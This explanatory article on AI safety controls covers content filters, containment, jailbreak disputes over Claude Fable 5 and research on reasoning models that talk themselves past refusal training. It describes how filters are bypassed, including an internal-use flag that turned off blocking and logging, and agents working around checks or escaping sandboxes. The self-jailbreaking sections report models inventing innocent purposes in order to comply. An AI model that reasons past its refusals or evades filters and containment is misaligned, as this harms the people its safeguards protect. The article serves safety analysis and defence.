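# Could a model that bypasses its own content filters also evade wider safety controls? The argument and the containment measures

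## Content filters and the other controls around a model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers train it first on a huge body of writing and then on examples of how an assistant should answer. The product people use also includes ordinary software around the model, some of it for safety. A *content filter*, also called a safety classifier, is a separate detector that reads a model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and blocks whatever breaks a policy. *Containment* means the measures outside the model that limit what it can reach or affect, such as restrictions on its access to files and the internet.

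When a model gets past its content filter, people often worry that it could get past containment too. How strongly a filter failure suggests that containment could also fail depends on what each control acts on, where it sits, and whether the two share a weakness.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a chemist asks an AI *agent* to collect published toxicity figures for a group of pesticides, run a statistical analysis and email the result to a colleague. An agent is a model that works over many steps using tools, such as a web browser or a program that executes code. The request may first go to an input filter, which receives only the chemist's words. The filter runs before the model produces anything, so it can stop the request but cannot take the reply into account.

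A request that passes goes to the model, which has had *refusal training* to make it decline certain requests. This training adds no separate component, because the model's tendency to refuse is stored in the same numerical weights as its knowledge of subjects such as chemistry. The model can decline the whole request or answer only the harmless part. Anthropic describes its Claude models as relying on a combination of written training principles, human feedback and prompt classifiers, so training and filtering overlap by design. A *jailbreak* is a user input that gets a model to produce what its content restrictions (the rules about what it may output) forbid.

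The model generates its reply in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, it computes many intermediate numbers called activations. A *probe* is a small detector that uses these numbers to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. An output filter checks the text itself as it appears. Either can stop a reply partway through, though the user may already have read the beginning.

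Unlike a model in a plain chat, the chemist's agent also acts, and some of the text it produces is an instruction to a tool, e.g. to download a table or send a message. Permissions determine whether that instruction has any effect, so an agent with no access to an email account cannot send email from it, whatever it writes. Code that the agent writes runs in a *sandbox*, a computing environment isolated from other systems. A well-built sandbox keeps the code away from machines and websites that the task does not need. A *monitor* watches the agent's actions or reasoning and raises an alert or stops the work. It can examine a whole run, including a series of steps that each look harmless alone. A monitor that reads the record afterwards can prompt a response, but too late to prevent the first harmful step. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has separate headings for "asynchronous monitoring"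 and "blocking interventions", with sandboxing under the second.

If the agent mistakenly emailed the chemist's entire research folder to a stranger, the message might not break any content policy, and a filter for dangerous chemistry would have no reason to block it. Permissions, the sandbox or a monitor would have to prevent the harm. Lorica (2026) argues more generally in *The model may not be your biggest risk* that a mediocre model with broad write access can be more dangerous than a stronger one that is tightly confined.

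Developers combine these controls hoping for *defence in depth*, in which the failure of one safeguard does not by itself cause harm. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses an old comparison from safety engineering, in which safeguards are like slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a stack of slices blocks what a single slice would let through. The comparison holds only if the holes fall in different places, which researchers can measure, at least for filters.

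### How Anthropic trains a filter

Constitutional Classifiers are Anthropic's filters for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are named after the "constitution" that Sharma and colleagues start from, a list of rules in ordinary language that sets out which kinds of content the filter should permit and which it should block. In their example, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medicines but block help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Without the permitted categories, the filter tends to block anything that resembles the subject.

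A language model without refusal training then writes questions in all the categories, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers expand this material by translating it, paraphrasing it and rewriting it in the form of known jailbreaks. They also have a model generate new attacks automatically, and they add harmless queries to reduce false alarms. Finally, they fine-tune a language model, continuing its training on the labelled examples until it works as a detector. When a new danger appears, they can rewrite the constitution and generate new data.

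The first version placed one classifier before the model and another after it. The output classifier has the harder job, because users expect to read a reply while the model is still writing it. The classifier therefore has to forecast from an unfinished reply whether the finished one will be harmful. For a reply of T tokens with the label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), Sharma and colleagues minimise the loss

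L = λ · L_next-token + Σ L_BCE( y, p(harmful | first k tokens) ), summed over k = 1 … T.

The sum penalises a wrong forecast at every point in the reply (BCE is binary cross-entropy, the standard penalty for a yes-or-no prediction). The other term, weighted by λ, steadies training by keeping the classifier competent at ordinary text prediction. In use, the system stops the reply as soon as the score at any token exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful replies but also interrupts more harmless ones.

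A good detector helps little if the software around it does not act on the result. During the human tests of this system, one participant appeared to have defeated it completely. The investigation found that the classifier had correctly flagged the harmful text, but because of an implementation error, the software delivered up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

### What the filters stop, and at what cost

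Anthropic reports that the first version cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%, and Sharma and colleagues report a fall from 86% to less than 5%. They collected jailbreak attempts aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons and discarded those that failed even against a model with no refusal training. For the test they held back 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the data augmentation in training. The model behind the filters, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept its refusal training throughout. The 86% is therefore the rate at which refusal training alone failed against attempts selected for their strength, and it does not estimate how often an ordinary ill-intentioned user succeeds.

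In a smaller comparison in the same paper, which used a random sample of prompts from human testers, the filters provided nearly all of the protection. A model with neither refusal training nor filters gave a harmful answer about 16% of the time. Refusal training brought this down to about 14%, an input classifier to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%. The starting figure is probably low because testers had changed the meaning of their questions to get them past the safeguards.

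The human testers, or red teamers, were looking for a *universal* jailbreak, a single strategy that works on the great majority of questions in a field. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom an estimated 183 took an active part, told them how the system worked and offered up to $15,000 for a successful report. None of the 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model gives. Anthropic later reported that a bug-bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak of the first generation, so the absence of one here applies only to this exercise.

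It also comes from a prototype that refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product. The improved classifiers, which produced the 86% and under-5% figures, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They affected chemistry questions more than the average rise in refusals suggests.

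*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor meant to reduce both drawbacks and close a gap in the original design. The two original classifiers judged prompt and reply separately, but a reply can look harmless until it is read with its prompt. The successor uses an "exchange classifier", which scores the two together. On its own, this change made the filters use about 50% more compute than the old pair. The successor reduces compute by working in two stages. A lightweight detector screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive one. Because a false alarm at the first stage only triggers a second check, the first stage can flag exchanges more readily.

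In the final system that first stage is a linear probe, about the simplest detector there is. At each token it computes

p(harmful) = σ( w · a + b ),

where a is the list of activations, w a list of learned weights, b a constant and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model has already computed a, so the probe costs almost nothing. For an open model of 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues put it at roughly 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against about 8 billion for a separate classifier of modest size.

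Two conversations may open with the same harmless words, and only one may turn dangerous later. With a standard loss, the shared opening would be labelled harmful in one conversation and harmless in the other, which would teach the probe to score all of it at 50%. Cunningham and colleagues give almost no weight to positions that the probe scores as harmless, so it can keep giving the opening a low score. They also average the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training so that a single spike does not get a whole conversation classified as harmful.

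The probe and the external classifier have different weaknesses, as the Swiss-cheese picture requires. On about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose work had not gone into the training data, their scores agreed less closely than those of two external classifiers did. Combining the probe with a small external classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two external classifiers, and used less compute. But both detectors learned from the same kind of data to recognise the same kind of content, and their independence from each other does not show whether a sandbox would fail independently of them.

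The finished system uses both. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the deciding score is 0.55 times the probe's output plus 0.45 times the classifier's. In a month-long "shadow" trial, which scored live Claude Sonnet 4.5 conversations alongside the normal service, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic reports this as an 87% drop from the old 0.38%. The drop is closer to a third when measured against the version of the older design that Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt for their own comparison, which flagged 0.073%. The extra computation fell much further, to roughly 1% on top of running the model.

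Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts on the new system. They found one serious vulnerability, which Cunningham and colleagues define as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted answer. Testing of the older design had found 13 in 695,000 attempts. That rate would predict three or four in the new trial, so the result suggests an improvement but rests on very few events. The testers found no universal jailbreak in the new system. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks in the intermediate version, which had two stages but no probe, using substantial effort and automated tools.

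### Other filters, other trade-offs

Anthropic tested its own product in one narrow field. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared six filters from different makers on 417 harmful prompts in ten categories, each paired with a harmless prompt on the same topic. The table gives the results for plain prompts, without jailbreaks.

| Filter | Type | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts wrongly flagged |
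|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation API | Trained classifier | 77% | 5% |
| LlamaGuard | Fine-tuned language model | 96% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | Fine-tuned language model | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | Fine-tuned language model | 46% | 6% |
| GradSafe | Reads the model's gradients | 98% | 12% |
| o3 | General reasoning model as judge | 99% | 14% |

PromptGuard's perfect score is worthless because it also flagged every harmless prompt. The study's main claim is that at least one filter can detect nearly every jailbreak technique tested, and PromptGuard would meet that condition without distinguishing jailbreaks from harmless prompts. The result for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, is stronger evidence. Usually fewer than 5% of jailbreak attempts got past it at both the input and the output stage. However, o3 took about 250 times as long per sample as LlamaGuard and raised false alarms more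 than twice as often. The harmless requests that the filters wrongly flagged included one for a tutorial on the history of bomb technology and one for a poem about the Holocaust.

LlamaGuard, the best all-rounder on plain prompts, performed much less evenly under attack. The share of attempts it missed at both stages ranged from zero to nearly half, depending on the jailbreak and the model behind the filter, though this count includes attempts the model would have refused anyway. A filter's accuracy on ordinary traffic is thus a poor guide to how well it withstands deliberate attacks. Xin and colleagues also used older models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4 Turbo, and attacks designed mostly to beat the model rather than a filter. Real attackers would adapt to the filter, as Anthropic's paid testers did.

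### Coverage

All of these figures describe traffic that went through a filter. The developer configures which conversations are filtered, and can get this wrong even when the filter itself works perfectly. Anthropic's safeguards plan deliberately allows certain users to have models whose output the classifiers do not restrict, but the company's largest known exemption was accidental.

Anthropic released its first models with blocking classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not check any exchanges on the platforms where outside contractors converse with models and rate their answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which drew on the company's August risk report. About 50,000 people had this access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they produced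 some 133 million exchanges. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a long commentary on the same document, gives the same figures and also attributes the gap to a software flag for "internal use" that the contractor traffic carried.

The flag switched off both blocking and logging, two safeguards that look independent on a diagram. Flagged conversations therefore left no trace in any review system, and reviewers could find them later only by going back to the raw transcripts. Any refusal training these models had still applied, because it is part of their weights, which the flag did not change.

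Anthropic then used a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, to check everything that people had typed during the eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from deliberate red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations with possible dual use, and the company judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk. That judgment seems fair given what they found, though they could find only what Sonnet 5 had flagged.

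The episode led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk its models posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low". The Next Web notes that the company's risk report from that month had not considered the contractor platforms. Anthropic also now thinks it more likely that similar undiscovered gaps exist. thezvi considers this the right thing to worry about, and adds that if someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had gone around them without needing a jailbreak.

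## The difference between restricting content and restricting capability

Filters and refusal training enforce *content restrictions*, the rules about what a model may output. A *capability restriction* limits what a system can do. Developers can set it inside the model, by removing knowledge, or around the model, by removing tools, permissions or network access. For eleven months, Anthropic's contractors talked to models with no blocking filter for biological weapons. The potential harm depended on what those models knew and what they could access, which a filter would not have changed.

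To tell content restrictions from capability restrictions, suppose that the model is willing to help and no filter blocks its output. If the system can then do the harmful task, only content restrictions were preventing it. If it still lacks the necessary knowledge, tool or connection, a capability restriction is in force.

A company might let a model answer questions about its customer database, and a user might ask it to delete the records. Refusal training may lead the model to decline, and a filter may block the command. If both fail and the model's account has permission to delete, the command will delete the records. If the account can only read, the database will reject even a correctly written delete command.

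What counts as a capability restriction depends on the harm. When the text itself is dangerous, as with instructions for making a poison, a model can cause the harm through a chat window alone. Cutting off its network access does not help, because the user can already read the answer. Only a lack of the relevant knowledge would count as a capability restriction. In the database case, any competent coding model can write the delete command, so only its permission to run the command matters.

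Capability restrictions fail too. An administrator can grant a permission by mistake, and a sandbox can have a software flaw. A clever prompt may change what a model agrees to write, but it does not add a permission to an account. However, a model that is good at hacking might find the flaw in its own sandbox, so what a model knows affects how well the limits around it hold.

### Removing knowledge: Kimi K3.1 Pro

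Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, tried to reduce hacking knowledge in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download, run and modify it. A filter on Moonshot's servers does not affect downloaded copies. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) points out that the developer is also less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards. Refusal training is contained in the downloaded weights, but people who can modify the model can remove it. To keep an ability from every user, Moonshot had to leave it out before release.

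Moonshot found that its model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as the later stages of training grew. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in the tasks for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. For the open release, Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

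Moonshot then measured the effect of the cuts on an internal benchmark built from recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to produce a working exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released model solved 81% and its predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

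Only the comparison between the uncut version (90.5%) and the released model (81%) isolates the effect of removing the data, since K3 had much less training of every kind. Without the cuts, the additional training would have raised the score by about 57 points. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or one sixth. The released model fails twice as many tasks as the uncut version (19% against 9.5%), but an attacker who can choose among many flaws loses little when the model fails on one in five.

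The benchmark may understate the difference between the two versions because a score of 90.5% is close to the ceiling. Harder tasks might separate them more clearly. The hint also helps the model find the flaw, so the figures are weaker evidence of how the cuts affected its ability to find flaws unaided.

Still, there are good reasons to expect a modest effect. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it could misbehave and test the idea, and ordinary programming exercises train the same skills. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* also describes the new model as K3 with substantially more post-training, and leaving security material out of that added training would presumably not erase what K3 had already learned. A developer who filtered the data from the beginning might achieve more, but would have to train a new model and perhaps lose some coding skill.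 We can't determine from Moonshot's comparison whether that approach would work better.

Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid extending the frontier of hacking ability with its open weights, not to make the model harmless. By its own count, a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored higher, at 85.7%. An outside test gives a better idea of how capable the model remained. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared the two models on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Neither model completed the hardest range. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June only to a small number of trusted partners, and by November anyone could download a model that performed about as well on these ranges.

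So Moonshot reduced the capability without removing it. When K3.1 Pro doesn't refuse, it can still do most of what the cuts were meant to make harder. Even a more thorough removal could be partly reversed in ways that a missing permission could not. A model with a search tool can look up some of what it never learned, and anyone with the weights can train it further on the missing material.

### Removing tools: the same filter around a chatbot and an agent

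Suppose the same model runs behind the same filter in two products. The first is a chatbot with no tools. The second is an agent with an open network connection and a shell, a text interface for running commands on a computer. A user disguises a request for help breaking into a company's server, and the filter misses it in both products.

The chatbot prints advice and perhaps some code. The user has to run the code, make sense of the error messages and come back with questions. This might save an expert some time, but a beginner might well get stuck. The agent can run the code against the server, read the error, correct the code and try again for as long as the session lasts. The filter made the same mistake in both cases, but the agent left much less of the work to a person.

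If the developer removes the agent's network connection but leaves the shell, the agent can still write and test code inside its sandbox, but it cannot reach the server. If the developer also removes the shell, the agent can only produce text, like a chatbot. Both limits apply even if nobody recognises the request as harmful.

An agent can be easier or harder to filter than a chatbot. A chatbot may provide all the harmful information in one answer, while an agent produces a long series of commands and results, each of which gives the filter another chance to detect an attack. But the separate commands can look like routine administration. Tools make a missed attack more damaging, and whether they also make a miss more likely depends on the task.

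OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates Astra, then awaiting release, as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. This means that "with the right tools and access" it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The published scores come from Astra with the access that OpenAI gives defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The default version has tighter safeguards, so ordinary customers should not expect the same performance. The less restricted version is still the right one to measure when judging what a failed filter would release.

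### What Fable 5's cyber classifiers cover

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 show how content restrictions can make the same model look different. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model, but that Fable 5, the version for general use, has much stronger safeguards. It describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, while Fable 5 "provides no such unique offensive capabilities". Both statements can be true only if the second describes Fable 5 with its safeguards working. If those safeguards failed completely, Fable 5 would have the abilities of Mythos 5.

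The most important of these safeguards are the cyber classifiers, and Anthropic has published a list of what they should and should not block. It has four categories:

- Prohibited use offers attackers far more than it offers defenders. Examples are ransomware and other malware, data theft, and sabotage of power or water systems. The classifiers should block all of it.
- High-risk dual use is daily work for security professionals but closely resembles an attack, e.g. breaking into a client's network to test its defences, or developing exploits. Anthropic expects to block this until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.
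- Low-risk dual use leans towards defence and includes scanning publicly accessible systems. Many such requests get through, but the classifiers still block a large fraction.
- Benign use covers debugging, installing patches, analysing malware, general network administration and similar work. The classifiers should leave it alone.

The large fraction of blocked low-risk requests is deliberate. Anthropic sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a disguised harmful request has to look more harmless to get through. It calls this range of blocked but probably harmless requests the safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

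In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a bypass that, in Anthropic's view, reached only this margin. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary programming more often.

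Fable 5 may look for software flaws that other widely available models can find, but the classifiers should stop it from finding flaws that those models cannot. This boundary will therefore move as other models improve, even if Fable 5 stays the same. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks also compares them with what is already available. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools gets the lowest rating, however completely it defeats the filter. One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it at the time would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

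These classifiers do not cover scams without malware, web scraping or the theft of cryptocurrency wallets, although separate classifiers cover some of these topics. For an agent, the benign category matters more than these omissions. An agent that wipes the wrong server while cleaning up a company's cloud account is doing general administration, which the classifiers are designed to allow.

Breaking out of a virtual machine or container, two common kinds of sandbox, is listed as high-risk dual use, so in this case Fable 5's content filter and its containment guard against the same event. But the classifier can help only if it classifies the attempt as an attack. An agent that reaches a system through a connection left open by mistake may never do anything that looks like an attack.

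### Hard cases

A tool call, the instruction by which an agent uses a tool, is both text and an action. A content filter and a permission check can both apply to it before the software carries it out. An instruction to delete a folder, for example, may have the same wording whether the folder holds temporary files or the only copy of a company's accounts, so the filter has to use context to determine whether to block it. A permission that excludes the accounts folder does not depend on that judgment. If the filter wrongly allows the call, the software will carry it out unless a capability restriction prevents it. The filter is therefore a content restriction even when the content is a command.

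Filters can nevertheless change what an agent does. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, and that flagged requests are handled the same way in chat and in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. While the classifiers work, the agent does less hacking, so someone who saw only its behaviour might conclude that it lacked the skill. If a classifier misses something, an agent that lacks the skill still cannot carry out the attack, but Fable 5 has the skill and whatever tools its user has given it.

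Rerouting is harder to classify because it restricts capability, but only for requests that a classifier catches. When a Fable classifier flags a request, Anthropic's apps by default pass it to a less capable model, currently Opus 4.8 for hacking and Opus 5 for biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Opus 5 was chosen because it lacks Fable 5's level of biological capability and cannot help a malicious user as much. Even if Opus 5 complied with a harmful request, it would have less knowledge to offer. After rerouting, the conversation stays with the weaker model, but the user can switch back at any time. Any request that the classifier misses goes to Fable 5 at full capability.

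How much capability rerouting removes also depends on the task. In the Amazon case, Opus 4.8 and other models found the same flaws as Fable 5, so the switch removes very little for flaws of that difficulty. It matters for work that only the stronger model can do. Anthropic can also adjust the restriction without changing either model. In August 2026 it narrowed the biology classifier, which reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 now answers many questions that used to go to Opus 5, using knowledge it already had.

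Refusals are the easiest of these cases to misread, because "I can't help with that" sounds like a statement about ability. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests with cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The refusal rate doesn't measure hacking ability, and Astra is also much better at hacking than Sol. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits for known flaws, and succeeded far more often than Sol on a newer set of flaws. Jailbreaks should therefore work less often against Astra's refusal training, but one that gets past every safeguard would give the attacker a more capable model.

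The table sorts these restrictions by the same test.

| Restriction | What it limits | What the system can do if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Which requests the model agrees to | Everything its knowledge and tools allow, unless a filter steps in |
| Content filter | Which text gets through | Everything its knowledge and tools allow, unless the model refuses |
| Rerouting to a weaker model | The ability available for flagged requests | Answer with the stronger model's full ability |
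| Removing knowledge | What the model knows how to do | Use the knowledge, but only through the tools and connections it has |
| Removing tools or permissions | Which actions its text can set off | Take those actions wherever its network access reaches |
| Cutting network access | Which machines it can reach | Contact outside machines, which may have protections of their own |

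## Three things that "bypassing its own filter" can mean

People say that a model "bypassed its own filter" to describe three different events: a user tricked the model with a jailbreak, the model reasoned its way past its refusal training without being tricked, or an agent worked around an external check that blocked its task. These events differ in who does the bypassing and which control fails, so they are evidence of different things.

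### A user jailbreaks the model: the dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Shortly afterwards, a hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" it and posted screenshots of answers on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company replied that the post did not show a jailbreak of its safety systems.

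According to Anthropic, Pliny had only coaxed the model into carrying on after it refused, which is possible with nearly all large language models. The classifiers that guard against the most dangerous uses run separately from the model, so overcoming its refusals did not switch them off. The company also concluded that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. (Fable 5 passes flagged requests to a weaker model, so an answer from another model might even mean that a classifier had worked, but SecurityWeek does not report where those answers came from.)

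The security expert Bruce Schneier took the opposite view on his blog, Schneier on Security. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) describes Fable 5's guardrails against cyberattacks and adds that the restriction "was bypassed within days".

Much of this disagreement is about which restriction people mean. Anthropic says the refusal training failed but the classifiers worked. If a jailbreak is any input that gets a model to produce what its content restrictions forbid, Pliny probably had one, though it may have been of very little use to an attacker. Anthropic was using a narrower definition, which required a true jailbreak to defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a sophisticated cyberattack. By the end of June it was using the word more loosely, and it put all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then into a "minor" category. Outsiders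 cannot settle the factual part of the dispute from screenshots. Anthropic can check its logs, but it has an obvious interest in the answer.

The second claim had much larger consequences. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that the Amazon researchers had reported a bypass. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

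Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argues that the order applied the wrong standard. If one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, it says, developers would essentially have to stop releasing new ones. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic expected that someone would probably find one eventually. It aimed to make universal jailbreaks very hard to produce, keep other jailbreaks narrow, and detect successful attacks quickly, which is why it keeps customer data from Fable for 30 days.

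That is a good argument as long as the jailbreaks stay narrow. A government that learns of one three days after launch can't tell how many others there are, and tests that find no jailbreak give only limited reassurance about attacks nobody has tried. Anthropic says researchers from CAISI, the US government's testing centre, have since examined both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong.

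Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, went further than Anthropic, which had shown her the report for an unpaid assessment. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) quotes her telling The Atlantic that the report showed "the model working as intended". It also quotes her own post, in which she denied that this was a guardrail bypass at all. She argued that the requests were defensive and that a developer could not remove the ability behind them without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

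However, Fable 5 refused one request in the same exercise before complying with another, so some safeguard did apply to closely related work. Anthropic's position seems to fit the evidence better. Anthropic accepts that the researchers got past the safeguards, but says that what they obtained falls within the safety margin, which covers requests that are probably harmless.

The users defeated the controls, so Fable 5 did not need to be good at defeating them itself, and several weaker models could match what the users obtained. A successful jailbreak shows only that a model's refusals are inconsistent, not that it wants to escape its restrictions. The episode is more informative about the defence. Defensive and offensive security work overlap so much that a classifier will make mistakes wherever the developer draws the line, and the mistakes in June appear to have done little harm.

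Other frontier models have had worse failures. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, published by AI Frontiers, reports that a universal jailbreak made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks. One of its authors had also tested four frontier models by combining simple techniques that anyone can look up, and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of them. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that attack methods are improving too, and that the AI Security Institute developed a more powerful one in February 2026.

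### Grading a jailbreak

After the dispute, Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter for security professionals, compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

The draft scale for cyber jailbreaks runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each step to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores:

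- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. If the answer is nowhere, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.
- Breadth is how many different offensive tasks the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores zero here.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
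- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work gets zero.

The total sets a minimum rating, which assessors may raise. They might do so if a narrow jailbreak had produced a single very damaging result, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to fix the problem. The company's examples include a CJS-4 rating for a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, and a CJS-0 rating for one that produces a standard attack from common tutorials (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

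The Amazon finding would presumably also be rated CJS-0, based on Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. That rating would measure what an attacker gained, which is useful for deciding how urgently to respond but is a poor measure of how well the filter worked. The score can also fall while the filter stays the same. A jailbreak that released only Kimi K3.1 Pro's level of hacking skill from Fable 5 would be less serious now than in June, because anyone can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

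The scale has no axis for the model's own disposition. This makes sense for a jailbreak, where the user has the harmful intention, but it means a CJS rating is little help in judging whether a model would try to evade a control on its own initiative.

### A model reasons past its own refusal training

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. These steps help with hard problems in mathematics and programming, but they can also lead the model to comply with a request it would otherwise have refused. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) was the first systematic study of this effect. Typically the model recognises that the request is harmful, then assumes an innocent purpose, such as research, that the user never mentioned.

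Yong and Bach took open-weight models that developers had trained further on reasoning problems and compared them with their base models. They gave each model 313 plainly harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without disguising them. A language model then rated the final answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The threshold for an unsafe answer was 2, low enough to include fairly mild cases.

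The base models gave unsafe answers less than 5% of the time, while the reasoning models did so 60% to 95% of the time. To find out how much of this was self-jailbreaking, Yong and Bach had GPT-5 search the chains of thought for sentences in which a reasoning model argued itself into complying. On 250 examples they had labelled by hand, GPT-5 found 93% of the real cases with few false alarms. Such sentences appeared in roughly 20% to 60% of the unsafe answers, depending on the model. Self-jailbreaking is therefore an important cause of the unsafe answers, but Yong and Bach accept that other mechanisms may explain the rest.

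The effect appeared in models from several developers, ranging from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. They included distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning and Nvidia's Nemotron. The s1.1 models had been trained on only 1,000 additional examples, mostly science problems and puzzles. Yong and Bach searched these examples for phrases common in self-jailbreaking and found none, so the models had probably not just copied the behavior from them.

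The models could also still recognize harmful requests. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, they correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal in their chain of thought. When the researchers asked whether the same requests were safe, the models classified 95% to 99% of them correctly.

If the models could recognise the harm, why did they comply? Yong and Bach looked for an answer in the activations of s1.1-7B. They first identified two directions in these numbers, one associated with complying and the other with judging a request to be harmful. For a direction v, they measured

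score = ⟨h, v⟩ / ‖V‖,

where h is the list of activations at the end of a sentence, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h points along v, and ‖V‖ is a constant that makes the scores comparable across the layers of the model.

During a self-jailbreaking sentence, the compliance score rose by 3.1 on average and the perceived-harm score fell by 2.9. The researchers then had the model regenerate each of these sentences until the new version contained no self-jailbreaking, keeping the preceding text unchanged. Both scores barely changed during the new sentences (−0.2 for compliance and 0.1 for perceived harm). This is good evidence that self-jailbreaking sentences help to cause the shift, rather than just reflecting a decision the model had already made. When the researchers artificially raised the perceived-harm score after a self-jailbreaking sentence, the model refused more often.

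These results complicate the claim that the models "know" a request is harmful. The models recognise the harm early in their reasoning and can state it when asked, but the internal signal associated with harm has weakened by the time they answer. So it would be misleading to say that they hold a firm judgment throughout and knowingly act against it.

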